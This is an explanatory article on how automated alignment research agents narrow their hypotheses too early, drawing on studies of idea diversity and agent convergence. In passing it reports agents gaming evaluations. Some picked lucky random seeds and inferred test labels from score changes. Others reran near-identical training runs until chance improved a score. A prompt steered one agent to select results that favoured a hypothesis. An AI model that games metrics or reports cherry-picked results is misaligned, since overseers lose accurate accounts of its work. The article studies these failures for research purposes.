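# Premature narrowing of hypotheses in automated alignment research

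## What is an automated alignment research pipeline, and when is narrowing premature?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it is experimental. A researcher trains a language model in a particular way, measures how its behaviour changes and tries to explain the change. An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a cluster of processors, so that it can do this kind of work over many steps without a person directing each one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, includes a system only if it, and not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research.

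An automated alignment research pipeline links these stages, from choosing a question to judging safety, and assigns some or all of them to agents. An agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR), after Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of the company's model Claude worked in parallel on one problem.

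A research effort's hypothesis space is the set of explanations, methods and framings it could still test. Each decision in the pipeline narrows that space, even one that hardly looks scientific, such as choosing a model that is cheap enough to train. Some narrowing is unavoidable, but it is premature when the effort drops a hypothesis that was still worth testing.

### From a question to a safety judgement

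Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user objects that it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. Suppose a laboratory wants to reduce this tendency and assigns the work to a group of AI agents.

The work begins with a statement of the problem, called a framing. The laboratory might write that the model gives up correct answers because human raters preferred agreeable replies during training. This explanation is plausible and suggests training on better ratings. But the behaviour could have other causes. The model may be unsure of its answer and treat an objection as evidence, in which case the fault lies in how it handles uncertainty. Or it may treat the objection as a request to play along. Agents told to fix the ratings have no reason to test either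 possibility.

The next choices are a metric and a model to study. Suppose the metric is the flip rate, the share of factual questions on which the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. It takes little compute and needs no human judge, but it leaves out every case without an answer key, such as flattery about a bad poem or silence about a flawed business plan. Worse, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The flip rate is a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the property researchers care about. Alignment research has little else to work with, because the true signal would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and wait to see. A small model allows many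 more runs, but short exchanges with it will not reveal sycophancy that works differently in large models or appears only late in long conversations.

These are starting commitments, choices fixed before the agents begin. The agents then review the literature. A search for papers on "sycophancy" returns papers that use that word. It is less likely to return research on the psychology of conformity or on survey respondents who agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, though either might suggest a mechanism for sycophancy.

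Then the agents propose ideas. They might list thirty, rank them by expected effect on the flip rate and keep five. Limits on the permitted methods also shorten the list. If the agents may only retrain the model, they cannot try an answer-first procedure, which needs no training and has the model commit to an answer before it receives the user's opinion.

Experiments remove more ideas. If each of the five ideas gets one run at default settings, an idea that fails because of a bug or a badly chosen learning rate looks the same as one that is wrong. The agents may then hill-climb, repeatedly making small changes to the leading method and keeping those that improve the score, without rerunning the other four ideas.

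Suppose the flip rate falls from 40% to 10%. The model may now weigh objections on their merits, or it may have only learned to repeat its first answer. To find out which, an agent could have the user object to wrong answers and count how often the model accepts the correction. If the agent instead reports a three-quarters reduction in sycophancy and moves on, it has dropped the second explanation without testing it. Researchers or agents may later include the result in an overall safety assessment, which combines many studies to estimate how likely the system is to be safe. Forty studies may agree, but if all of them used factual questions, their agreement doesn't show that the result holds for other kinds of questions.

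### How much of this agents do in late 2026

People still make most of the early choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's agents, and a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

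Agents are quickly getting better at carrying out research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. According to these figures, agents in October completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may reflect researchers' better sense of what to delegate. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor,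 GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. Agents have therefore begun to contribute to research ideas as well as execution.

Anthropic's figures use a different measure but show a similar pattern. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, adds that none of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously, though more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration with AI.

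These numbers describe AI research in general. For alignment, Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage, in which agents optimise against alignment metrics and build test environments while people set the targets, and a later one, in which agents invent the metrics and research paradigms and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The laboratories' own accounts look much closer to the early stage. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) suggests why metrics may lag behind experiments. Running alignment experiments takes largely the same skills as ordinary AI research, so agents will acquire them anyway, whereas deciding what to measure is conceptual work that lacks a verifiable signal of progress. If that is right, the number of experiments will grow well before the number of good framings does, and agents could do an enormous amount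 of competent work on a poorly chosen flip rate.

Laboratories still want to automate alignment research, mainly because they fear that alignment will fall behind capabilities. According to an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation probably explains most of the continuing speed. Anthropic argues that human researchers can also speed up alignment experiments by handing questions to agents on a very large scale. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because it hopes the research could help solve alignment. Bowkis and colleagues describe and criticise a longer-term plan behind these efforts, in which each generation of agents helps to align the next and the gap between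 generations stays small enough for the method to keep working.

### When narrowing comes too early

No programme can test everything. Four framings of sycophancy, five metrics, six models and fifty methods make 6,000 combinations. Testing one a day would take more than sixteen years, and most of the experiments would be a waste. Settling on one metric also makes results comparable, and agents would struggle to build on one another's work if they weren't.

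Decision theorists call this choice exploration versus exploitation. Exploiting means putting the next unit of effort into whatever looks best now, while exploring means putting it into something uncertain because the result may be informative. Once retraining has brought the flip rate down to 10%, another round of tuning is exploitation, and a first trial of the answer-first procedure is exploration. Which is better depends on the value of the next test relative to the effort it takes.

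That comparison gives a definition. Narrowing is premature when a research effort drops a hypothesis while one more test of it would still be worth more than the test costs. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is right, d the probability that the test detects it if it is right, V the value of finding it and c the cost of the test. Leaving false alarms aside, the test is worth running when

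p × d × V > c

Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth 100 units if found. A test uses resources worth 4 units and, if the hypothesis is right, detects it half the time. The expected gain from testing is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units, which exceeds 4, so dropping the hypothesis untested would be premature. This holds even though the hypothesis is probably false, because the definition concerns the decision at the time it was made.

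Suppose the agents run the test and it finds nothing. The probability that the hypothesis is right falls from 10% to about 5.3%, because the test would detect a correct hypothesis half the time. A second test of the same kind would take 4 units to run and return an expected 2.6, so the agents should stop. One failed test might not be enough reason to stop if the test were weaker or the hypothesis more valuable.

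The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. In the example the break-even probability is 8%, so a team that puts the chance at 5% would skip the test and a team that puts it at 10% would run it, and no one has a good way to tell which team is right. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The calculation also has to include what the same computing time would have produced elsewhere. If 4 units spent elsewhere would return 9, the hypothesis should wait but stay on the list. Looking only one test ahead can also undervalue a line of work that yields results only after several experiments, for instance because the first must go into building a tool.

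Automation most directly changes the cost of testing a hypothesis. Anthropic put the cost of its agents' research at about $22 per agent-hour. If agents reduced the cost of the test in the example from 4 units to 1, the break-even probability would drop from 8% to 2%, and many unlikely hypotheses would become worth keeping. This holds only if checking the result also gets cheaper, and Anthropic expects that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

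### Measuring the spread of ideas

It is easier to measure whether a group of agents has narrowed than whether it did so too early. The usual approach sorts ideas into method families, groups that share one basic technique, such as self-training (a model learns from its own outputs) or preference optimisation (it learns from comparisons between answers). Idea entropy is then the Shannon entropy, a measure of spread from information theory, of the ideas across those families:

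H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas in a family, not the probability from the previous formula, and the sum runs over every family that contains at least one idea. H is measured in bits and is zero if all ideas fall in one family.

If nine agents each have one idea, and the ideas belong to nine different families, each family has a share of 1/9 and contributes 0.352 bits. The total is 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine ideas. If six agents choose self-training and the other three each choose a family of their own, self-training contributes 0.39 bits and the other three families contribute 1.06 bits together, for a total of 1.45 bits. About 2.7 equally popular families would give the same total.

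A low H does not prove a mistake. Six agents may be in one family because good tests have ruled out the others. H also depends on how researchers define the families. Splitting the six self-training ideas into two families of three raises H from 1.45 to 2.11, although no agent has changed its plans. Grouping all nine ideas as retraining lowers it to zero. Comparisons therefore make sense only under a single sorting scheme, preferably one that the researchers fixed before they saw the ideas.

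An outsider would need the agents' logs to reconstruct which ideas they tried and abandoned, but such logs are scarce. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Even complete logs would include only the ideas the agents had. Nine agents could propose nine distinct ways of retraining the sycophantic model and reach the maximum 3.17 bits without any of them considering whether the model was simply unsure of its answers.

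## Do AI research agents explore a narrower range of ideas than people?

Outside alignment, researchers can compare agents' ideas with a large body of human work on the same topics. The results are mixed, and much depends on which decisions the agents made. Agents that chose their own questions stayed closer to existing papers than human researchers did, but some agents that were given a question and chose only the hypothesis or the analysis considered as wide a range of options as people did.

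### Ideas from the same five papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They paired five language models with five agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work. The simplest framework made a single request to the model. The others had the model revise its own idea repeatedly, work out a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, stage a discussion between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", or run a tournament among competing hypotheses.

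Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. All the frameworks except the simplest could also search for other papers, but only ones that already existed when the five came out. Every framework included instructions to be novel, and in one the idea had to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

To compare the ideas, Tang and Yang converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) is near zero when the texts are very similar in meaning. They built four measures from these distances, keywords and citation counts.

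| Measure | How Tang and Yang computed it | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the start | Distance from the average of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Match with later work | Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the next year that the ideas cover | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Likely impact | Citations of the 20 most similar human papers, adjusted for area and year | 0.387 | 0.492 |

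Agents scored lower than people on breadth in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics, and stayed closer to their starting papers in all 12. The human figure for breadth comes from the starting papers themselves, and the human figures for the other measures come from later papers that cited at least one starting paper.

Some of this gap probably comes from the design of the comparison. An agent that combines five papers will tend to produce something near their average. A human author who cites one of the five may have borrowed a single technique for a paper about something else, and the measure counts that paper as distant exploration. The comparison of breadth has a similar problem, because blends of several papers differ less from one another than the papers themselves do. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five abstracts and the same instructions.

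Embeddings also capture a text's topic better than its claim. "Sycophancy comes from human ratings" and "sycophancy does not come from human ratings" would get similar embeddings, although they are rival hypotheses. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists and tested whether common automatic measures could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. Distance between embeddings did little better than chance. This weakens Tang and Yang's case but doesn't refute it, because the test was about the novelty of single ideas, not the spread of a whole collection.

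The match with later work is harder to interpret as a measure of exploration. Agents get credit only for topics that people went on to study in large numbers, so an agent that proposed a good idea human researchers neglected would gain nothing. The impact measure is also weak. When Tang and Yang tried it on human papers, the citations of a paper's neighbours correlated at only 0.155 with the paper's own.

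OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only frontier model in the study, explored less broadly than the other four models, which were small, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. Its breadth was 0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers, although it did close the gap on likely impact.

Tang and Yang also measured novelty without using distances, by having a language model split each idea into a research question and one or more methods, then look for both in the starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% introduced a new method. The agents' novelty was mostly in their methods, even when the instructions asked for something unlike anything before. Tang and Yang give no matching figure for human papers, many of which also take their questions from earlier work, so this result does not show that people come up with new questions more often.

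### When the question is already fixed

Bao and colleagues took 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, extracted the puzzle that each one addressed, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for it. The 19 models without a reasoning mode gave similar answers. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before they respond, produced hypotheses about as diverse as those of the papers' authors.

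The models still almost never proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference to a disease. Authors proposed one in just 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. An average distance would not reveal this, because hypotheses can be widely spread and still all predict an effect.

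In a many-analyst study, many teams receive the same data and the same hypothesis to test, and each decides how to analyse the data. In one such study, 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

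Claude Code estimated 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Many models can still contain little variety, so Alizadeh and colleagues also compared them on 174 decisions, such as which countries to include and which kind of regression to run. They scored the similarity of two models by dividing the number of decisions both share by the number that appear in either one. The median score was 0.70 for pairs of Codex models and about 0.45 for pairs from the human teams, with Claude Code at about the human level. By this measure, Claude Code's models were about as varied as the human teams', and there were three times as many of them. Codex's models were clearly more uniform, so Alizadeh and colleagues' description of Codex as matching human methodological diversity is true only of the number of models.

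Even Claude Code narrowed some choices. Half of its runs used a set of 13 countries from an earlier paper, while a quarter of the human teams did. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never tried logistic regression, the usual alternative for yes-or-no outcomes.

The conclusions were much easier to influence than the designs. In one version of the task, the prompt told the agents to look at several defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with this prompt, up from 2 of 20 with the original. Its estimates hardly changed, and the share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which was within the margin of error. However, the agent reached its verdicts differently. Ten of the original conclusions quoted a decision rule from the agent's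 own plan, such as requiring four of six results to be significant, but only two did so under the new prompt.

The instruction barely affected Codex, which went from 3 supportive runs to 5. The study covers a single question, and nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so we can't tell from it whether people would have resisted better. But varied analyses are not enough to prevent premature narrowing. An agent can run fifty analyses, most of which find nothing, and still drop the rival hypothesis when it reports the answer that its instructions favour, even though the search looks thorough.

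### Does more variety lead to better results?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied the range of ideas agents explore on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent builds a predictive model for each competition and earns a medal if its score would place high enough on the leaderboard.

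Agents in this study began each task with up to five draft solutions. The researchers recorded each draft's architecture, or general type of predictive model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. They then computed idea entropy using architectures as the method families. Across 11,000 runs, agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals.

The correlation between variety and score is, alone, weak evidence that variety helps. The agents fell into two groups. Those running on OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss models averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first drafts and scored well, while those running on three other models averaged 2.8 and scored worse. A more capable model might both know more architectures and write better code.

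Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. The normal agents saw their earlier drafts, were told to vary their solutions, and moved from a simple first draft to more advanced ones. The researchers told the restricted agents to propose ideas similar to their earlier drafts, and removed both the instruction to vary solutions and the progression from simple to advanced. With these restrictions, the share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one framework and 8.4 in the other.

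Varied drafts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each of five drafts has a 20% chance of leading to a medal. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five rest on the same idea and share its flaws, the chance stays near 20%. Variety can therefore be worth some loss of quality. If one draft has a 20% chance and the other four have only 5% each, the chance of at least one success is still 35%, provided they are independent.

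The experiment supports only a limited conclusion. The restricted agents also lost the prompt that asked for advanced solutions, which may account for part of the drop. Agents did worse with less variety than normal, but that doesn't mean they would do better with more. Competitions also suit a varied search unusually well, because agents can usually tell from the score which draft to keep. An alignment team that tries five different ideas against a poor metric might keep the wrong one.

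### Why agents might favour the same ideas

Preference training is one possible cause. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to do well on those predictions. A familiar idea is easy to follow and seldom looks foolish, so raters may like it slightly better than a strange one. Training can turn this slight preference into a large difference in how often each idea appears. In the standard version of the method, the ideal result of training is a model that gives answer y with a probability proportional to

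π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability before preference training, r(y) is its predicted rating, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model proposes a familiar idea 50% of the time and two unusual ones 30% and 20% of the time. Nobody judges the unusual ideas to be bad, but the familiar idea's predicted rating is one unit higher than theirs. If β is 0.5, training raises the familiar idea's share to 88% and lowers the entropy of the three ideas from 1.49 bits to 0.64.

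Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that preference training makes models' scientific hypotheses less diverse. They rely on a 2023 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who found that this training reduced the diversity of models' outputs. Other evidence suggests that preference training is only part of the explanation. Bao and colleagues found that base models, which have not gone through it, did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than the trained versions. Reasoning models usually do go through preference training, yet their hypotheses matched the diversity of people's.

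The scientific literature is a more basic source of bias. Researchers publish what worked far more often than what failed, and they write a lot about popular methods. A model trained on these papers gets thousands of examples of a popular method, often with code it can copy. Its training data has no record of a method that several groups tried and abandoned without publishing, so it cannot distinguish that method from one nobody has tried. As an example of how much information this leaves out, Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on chemists' unpublished failures. The model chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

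There is little direct evidence that this bias shapes agents' choices. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed, and the paper lists "bias toward training data defaults" among six recurring problems. Four attempts are enough to identify a problem but too few to show how common it is.

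Giving agents a search tool does not seem to widen their range of ideas much. In Tang and Yang's study, the framework without search stayed closest to its starting papers, at a distance of 0.265, while the others ranged from 0.313 to 0.382. Breadth hardly differed, at 0.546 without search and between 0.541 and 0.570 with it. The frameworks differed in other ways too, but these results are consistent with search taking agents further from their starting papers without making their ideas much more varied.

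Bisht and colleagues tested how much variety a laboratory would gain by using models from several companies instead of relying on one model. They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. For the materials papers, the average similarity between hypotheses from different providers was 0.64, not far below the 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. After adjusting for near-duplicates, they estimated that ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models.

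These figures would mean more with a human comparison, since ten specialists who read the same paper might also propose similar extensions. The many-analyst study includes a human comparison, which points in the same direction. The median similarity between Claude Code and Codex analyses was 0.55, higher than between either agent's analyses and those of the human teams. A typical Claude Code analysis resembled a Codex analysis more than another Claude Code analysis. Adding the second company's agent would therefore have brought little new variety, and less than adding human analysts.

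Frameworks can still affect how varied an agent's ideas are. On MLE-bench, o3 used one of two architectures in 70% of its first drafts under one framework, while under another, four architectures made up about the same share. Bisht and colleagues argue that when agents criticise and rank one another's ideas, they only choose among ideas that the underlying model already tends to produce. That may be true of ranking, but instructions can change which ideas the model produces.

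### Inventing a method and proving a theorem

An agent could propose a wide range of ideas, none of them both new and good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to invent a better way of training language models. The test compared their attempts with a recent human invention that neither had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

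Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. When their ideas stopped working, both models reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. These reruns make the reported results unreliable, and they took computing time that the agents could have used to try another idea.

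Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper during training, but they still did not fully match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO had already worked for its inventors, so the fault probably lay in the implementation or the settings. This is the error described earlier, in which an agent drops a good idea because a failed run looks the same as a wrong idea.

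The test has a demanding standard, though, because it compares two models with a human success that people selected after the fact. No human team tried to invent an equally good method with the same budget, and many teams would have failed if they had.

Agents look much stronger when the problem is given and they only have to decide what to try next. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal excludes the choice of problem by design. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar contrast between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work, where agents still lack creativity and judgement, though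 better training might change that.

Mathematics is the clearest case of agents finding original ideas. In 2026, AI systems settled several long-open problems. An older system, FunSearch, is a simple example. Its language model writes programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one. In 2024, Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that FunSearch had found a larger cap set (a collection of grid points with no three on a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known, which a model that could only repeat its training data would not have found.

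Ding and colleagues argue that AI discoveries are trustworthy when a verifier determines what counts as correct, and the purest example is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Such a checker also reduces the resources needed to explore. In the earlier calculation, a hypothesis needed at least an 8% chance of being right to be worth testing. Suppose checking a finished proof takes 0.01 units of resources instead of 4, the checker accepts every valid proof, and success is again worth 100 units. A proof with one chance in 10,000 of being valid would be worth checking. Producing the proof also takes resources, but an agent can reasonably make thousands of strange attempts if a machine reliably discards the bad ones.

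A proof needs only one attempt to succeed, which may explain how agents that usually favour typical ideas can still make exceptional discoveries. Tang and Yang instead measured averages over all the ideas that agents produced. Their study did not check proofs, so its results on the breadth of agents' mathematical ideas do not show whether those ideas could lead to a successful proof.

The mathematical results are less informative about whether agents would question the problem itself. Mathematicians had posed the cap set problem long before FunSearch, and they agreed on what would count as a better answer. An alignment agent is in a similar position when it looks for a training method that lowers a sycophantic model's flip rate. It might find one that no person would have thought of, but no proof assistant can check whether the flip rate was the right thing to lower.

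## Do alignment research agents converge, and do different starting points prevent it?

In two Anthropic studies, published in April and August 2026, alignment research agents that chose their own ideas converged mostly on a few method families. Different starting points prevented this only in the April study, where agents with different assigned directions stayed spread out and got much better results. In the August study, agents that started from different human ideas converged after a few attempts each and scored no higher than agents given no ideas.

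### A weak teacher and a strong student

In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, and Anthropic announced the results on 14 April 2026. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The teacher predicted which of two replies to a chat message was better, and the agents had to train the student from these unreliable predictions.

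The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a result on test data, and the ceiling is the student's result when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents' score calls for some caution because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues caught agents picking out lucky random seeds and working out test labels from small changes in the score. The best method carried over to new datasets in mathematics and coding, but another top method made no measurable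 difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

The score of 0.97 came from a team in which each agent started with a different research direction. The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents worked out concrete ideas for themselves. For comparison, Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. That team improved much more slowly and finished with a lower score.

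To see whether the agents were converging, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, including self-training, distillation (one model learns to imitate another's outputs), data filtering, changes to the loss function and a catch-all category. At each step they computed the idea entropy across the active agents. It fell quickly in the team without directions, as the agents concentrated on a few families such as self-training, while the team with directions stayed spread out.

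The agents' ideas stayed different even though they could read one another's findings and copy one another's code. This matters more than the early differences, which are expected when agents start in different places.

Some of the ideas that worked came from directions where the researchers had expected the agents to fail. One of the stranger ones, called Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75 by training the student on only the half of the teacher's labels that fit how the student already groups similar examples internally. Another method, which reached 0.68, trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about and then on the full set. If the researchers had assigned only the directions they believed in, the team might never have tried some of these ideas. Wen and colleagues suggest that automated research may need diversity more than good taste in ideas.

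However, the study compared only one team of each kind. Nine agents that share their findings are not nine independent trials, because one good discovery can raise everyone's results. The study's confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling individual agents, so they don't capture how much a new team might differ.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This led to much worse results than vague directions did. The ideas clustered in a few families, again with self-training prominent, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the clustering without removing it. Many ideas also sounded principled but did not work. Agents committed to them in advance kept spending computing time on them, when they would otherwise have switched after the first bad results. The researchers did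 not test this at full scale, but they saw the same pattern in many development runs.

The clustered pool helps explain the collapse. Claude wrote those ideas before there were any scores, so the clustering can't have come from agents copying a leader. At least some of the convergence must come from what the model tends to propose.

### Ten alignment failures, 1,601 methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems, each a known alignment failure in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The report's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which in practice means those that public benchmarks already measure.

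For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent read the survey and the ranking of earlier methods, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one, as a percentage. They then took the geometric mean, so a method that scored 80%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks would score 43% overall. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

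Chen and colleagues sorted the methods by their main training technique. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Self-distillation trains it to match answers it produced under better conditions, for instance without pressure from the user. The last column of the table shows the best score on each failure.

| Alignment failure | Methods proposed | Leading technique | Its share | Best score |
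|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | Preference optimisation | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | Self-distillation | 98% | 26% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 57% |
| Power seeking | 125 | Preference optimisation | 95% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% | 79% |
| Deception | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 40% |
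| Social bias | 169 | Preference optimisation | 61% | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 67% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 39% |

In seven of the ten cases, one technique accounted for at least 88% of the proposals. Chen and colleagues describe every failure as a "method monoculture", but that term is too strong for the bottom three rows, where a second technique made up more than a third of the proposals.

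In two of those three, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and concealing uncertainty, the agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and moved to preference optimisation around the midpoint of the run, once it was doing better. So the agents could leave a favoured technique when another scored better. It is hard to say whether they switched too late. Preference optimisation might have done better just as clearly after ten methods, or it might have needed the refinements that came later.

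The table does not suggest that concentration alone leads to poor results. The agents were almost equally concentrated when they worked on reward hacking, where they scored best, and on sycophancy, where they scored worst. But the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so comparing scores across failures is a poor way to judge how well each team searched.

How narrow the agents' search looks also depends on how the methods are categorised. All 44 methods for reward hacking used preference optimisation, but Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten finer families, which an agent had drawn up from the literature. Under this finer classification, three teams kept exploring to the end of the run: those working on reward hacking, hallucination and privacy violation. Most of the other teams settled on a single mechanism partway through.

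Averaged over all ten runs, entropy across the finer families stayed at about half its maximum, falling slightly. With eight families, half the maximum is 1.5 bits, equivalent to using about 2.8 families equally often. The agents therefore varied the details of their methods considerably more than the table suggests, but they rarely questioned the basic technique.

Chen and colleagues, and Anthropic in its summary, attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. On sycophancy, nearly all the methods built on a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues that used synthetic training data. This fits the earlier argument about bias in training data, and 1,601 methods are far better evidence for it than Trehan and Chopra's four attempts. But popular methods may be popular because they work, and the agents also had practical reasons to choose them. For example, only two of the methods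 relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the half-hour limit on training.

Human researchers may converge in much the same way. For this study, 28 people with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agents' version closed 82% of the distance to a perfect score, and the human version closed 51%. But the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 160 attempts.

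### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues used the human proposals to test whether a better starting point would help. They launched 30 new runs, each starting from one of the proposals, and compared them with 30 runs on the same failures in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to implement the proposal faithfully, measure it and then try to improve it. They could bring in other ideas at any time and drop the proposal for a different mechanism if that clearly worked better after a fair trial.

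The two groups reached similar scores. Both had read a literature survey, so the experiment shows only that starting from a human idea added nothing noticeable to what the agents could already find. The number of runs per group ranged from seven on jailbreaks to one on power seeking, so a modest benefit on any single failure could easily have gone unnoticed.

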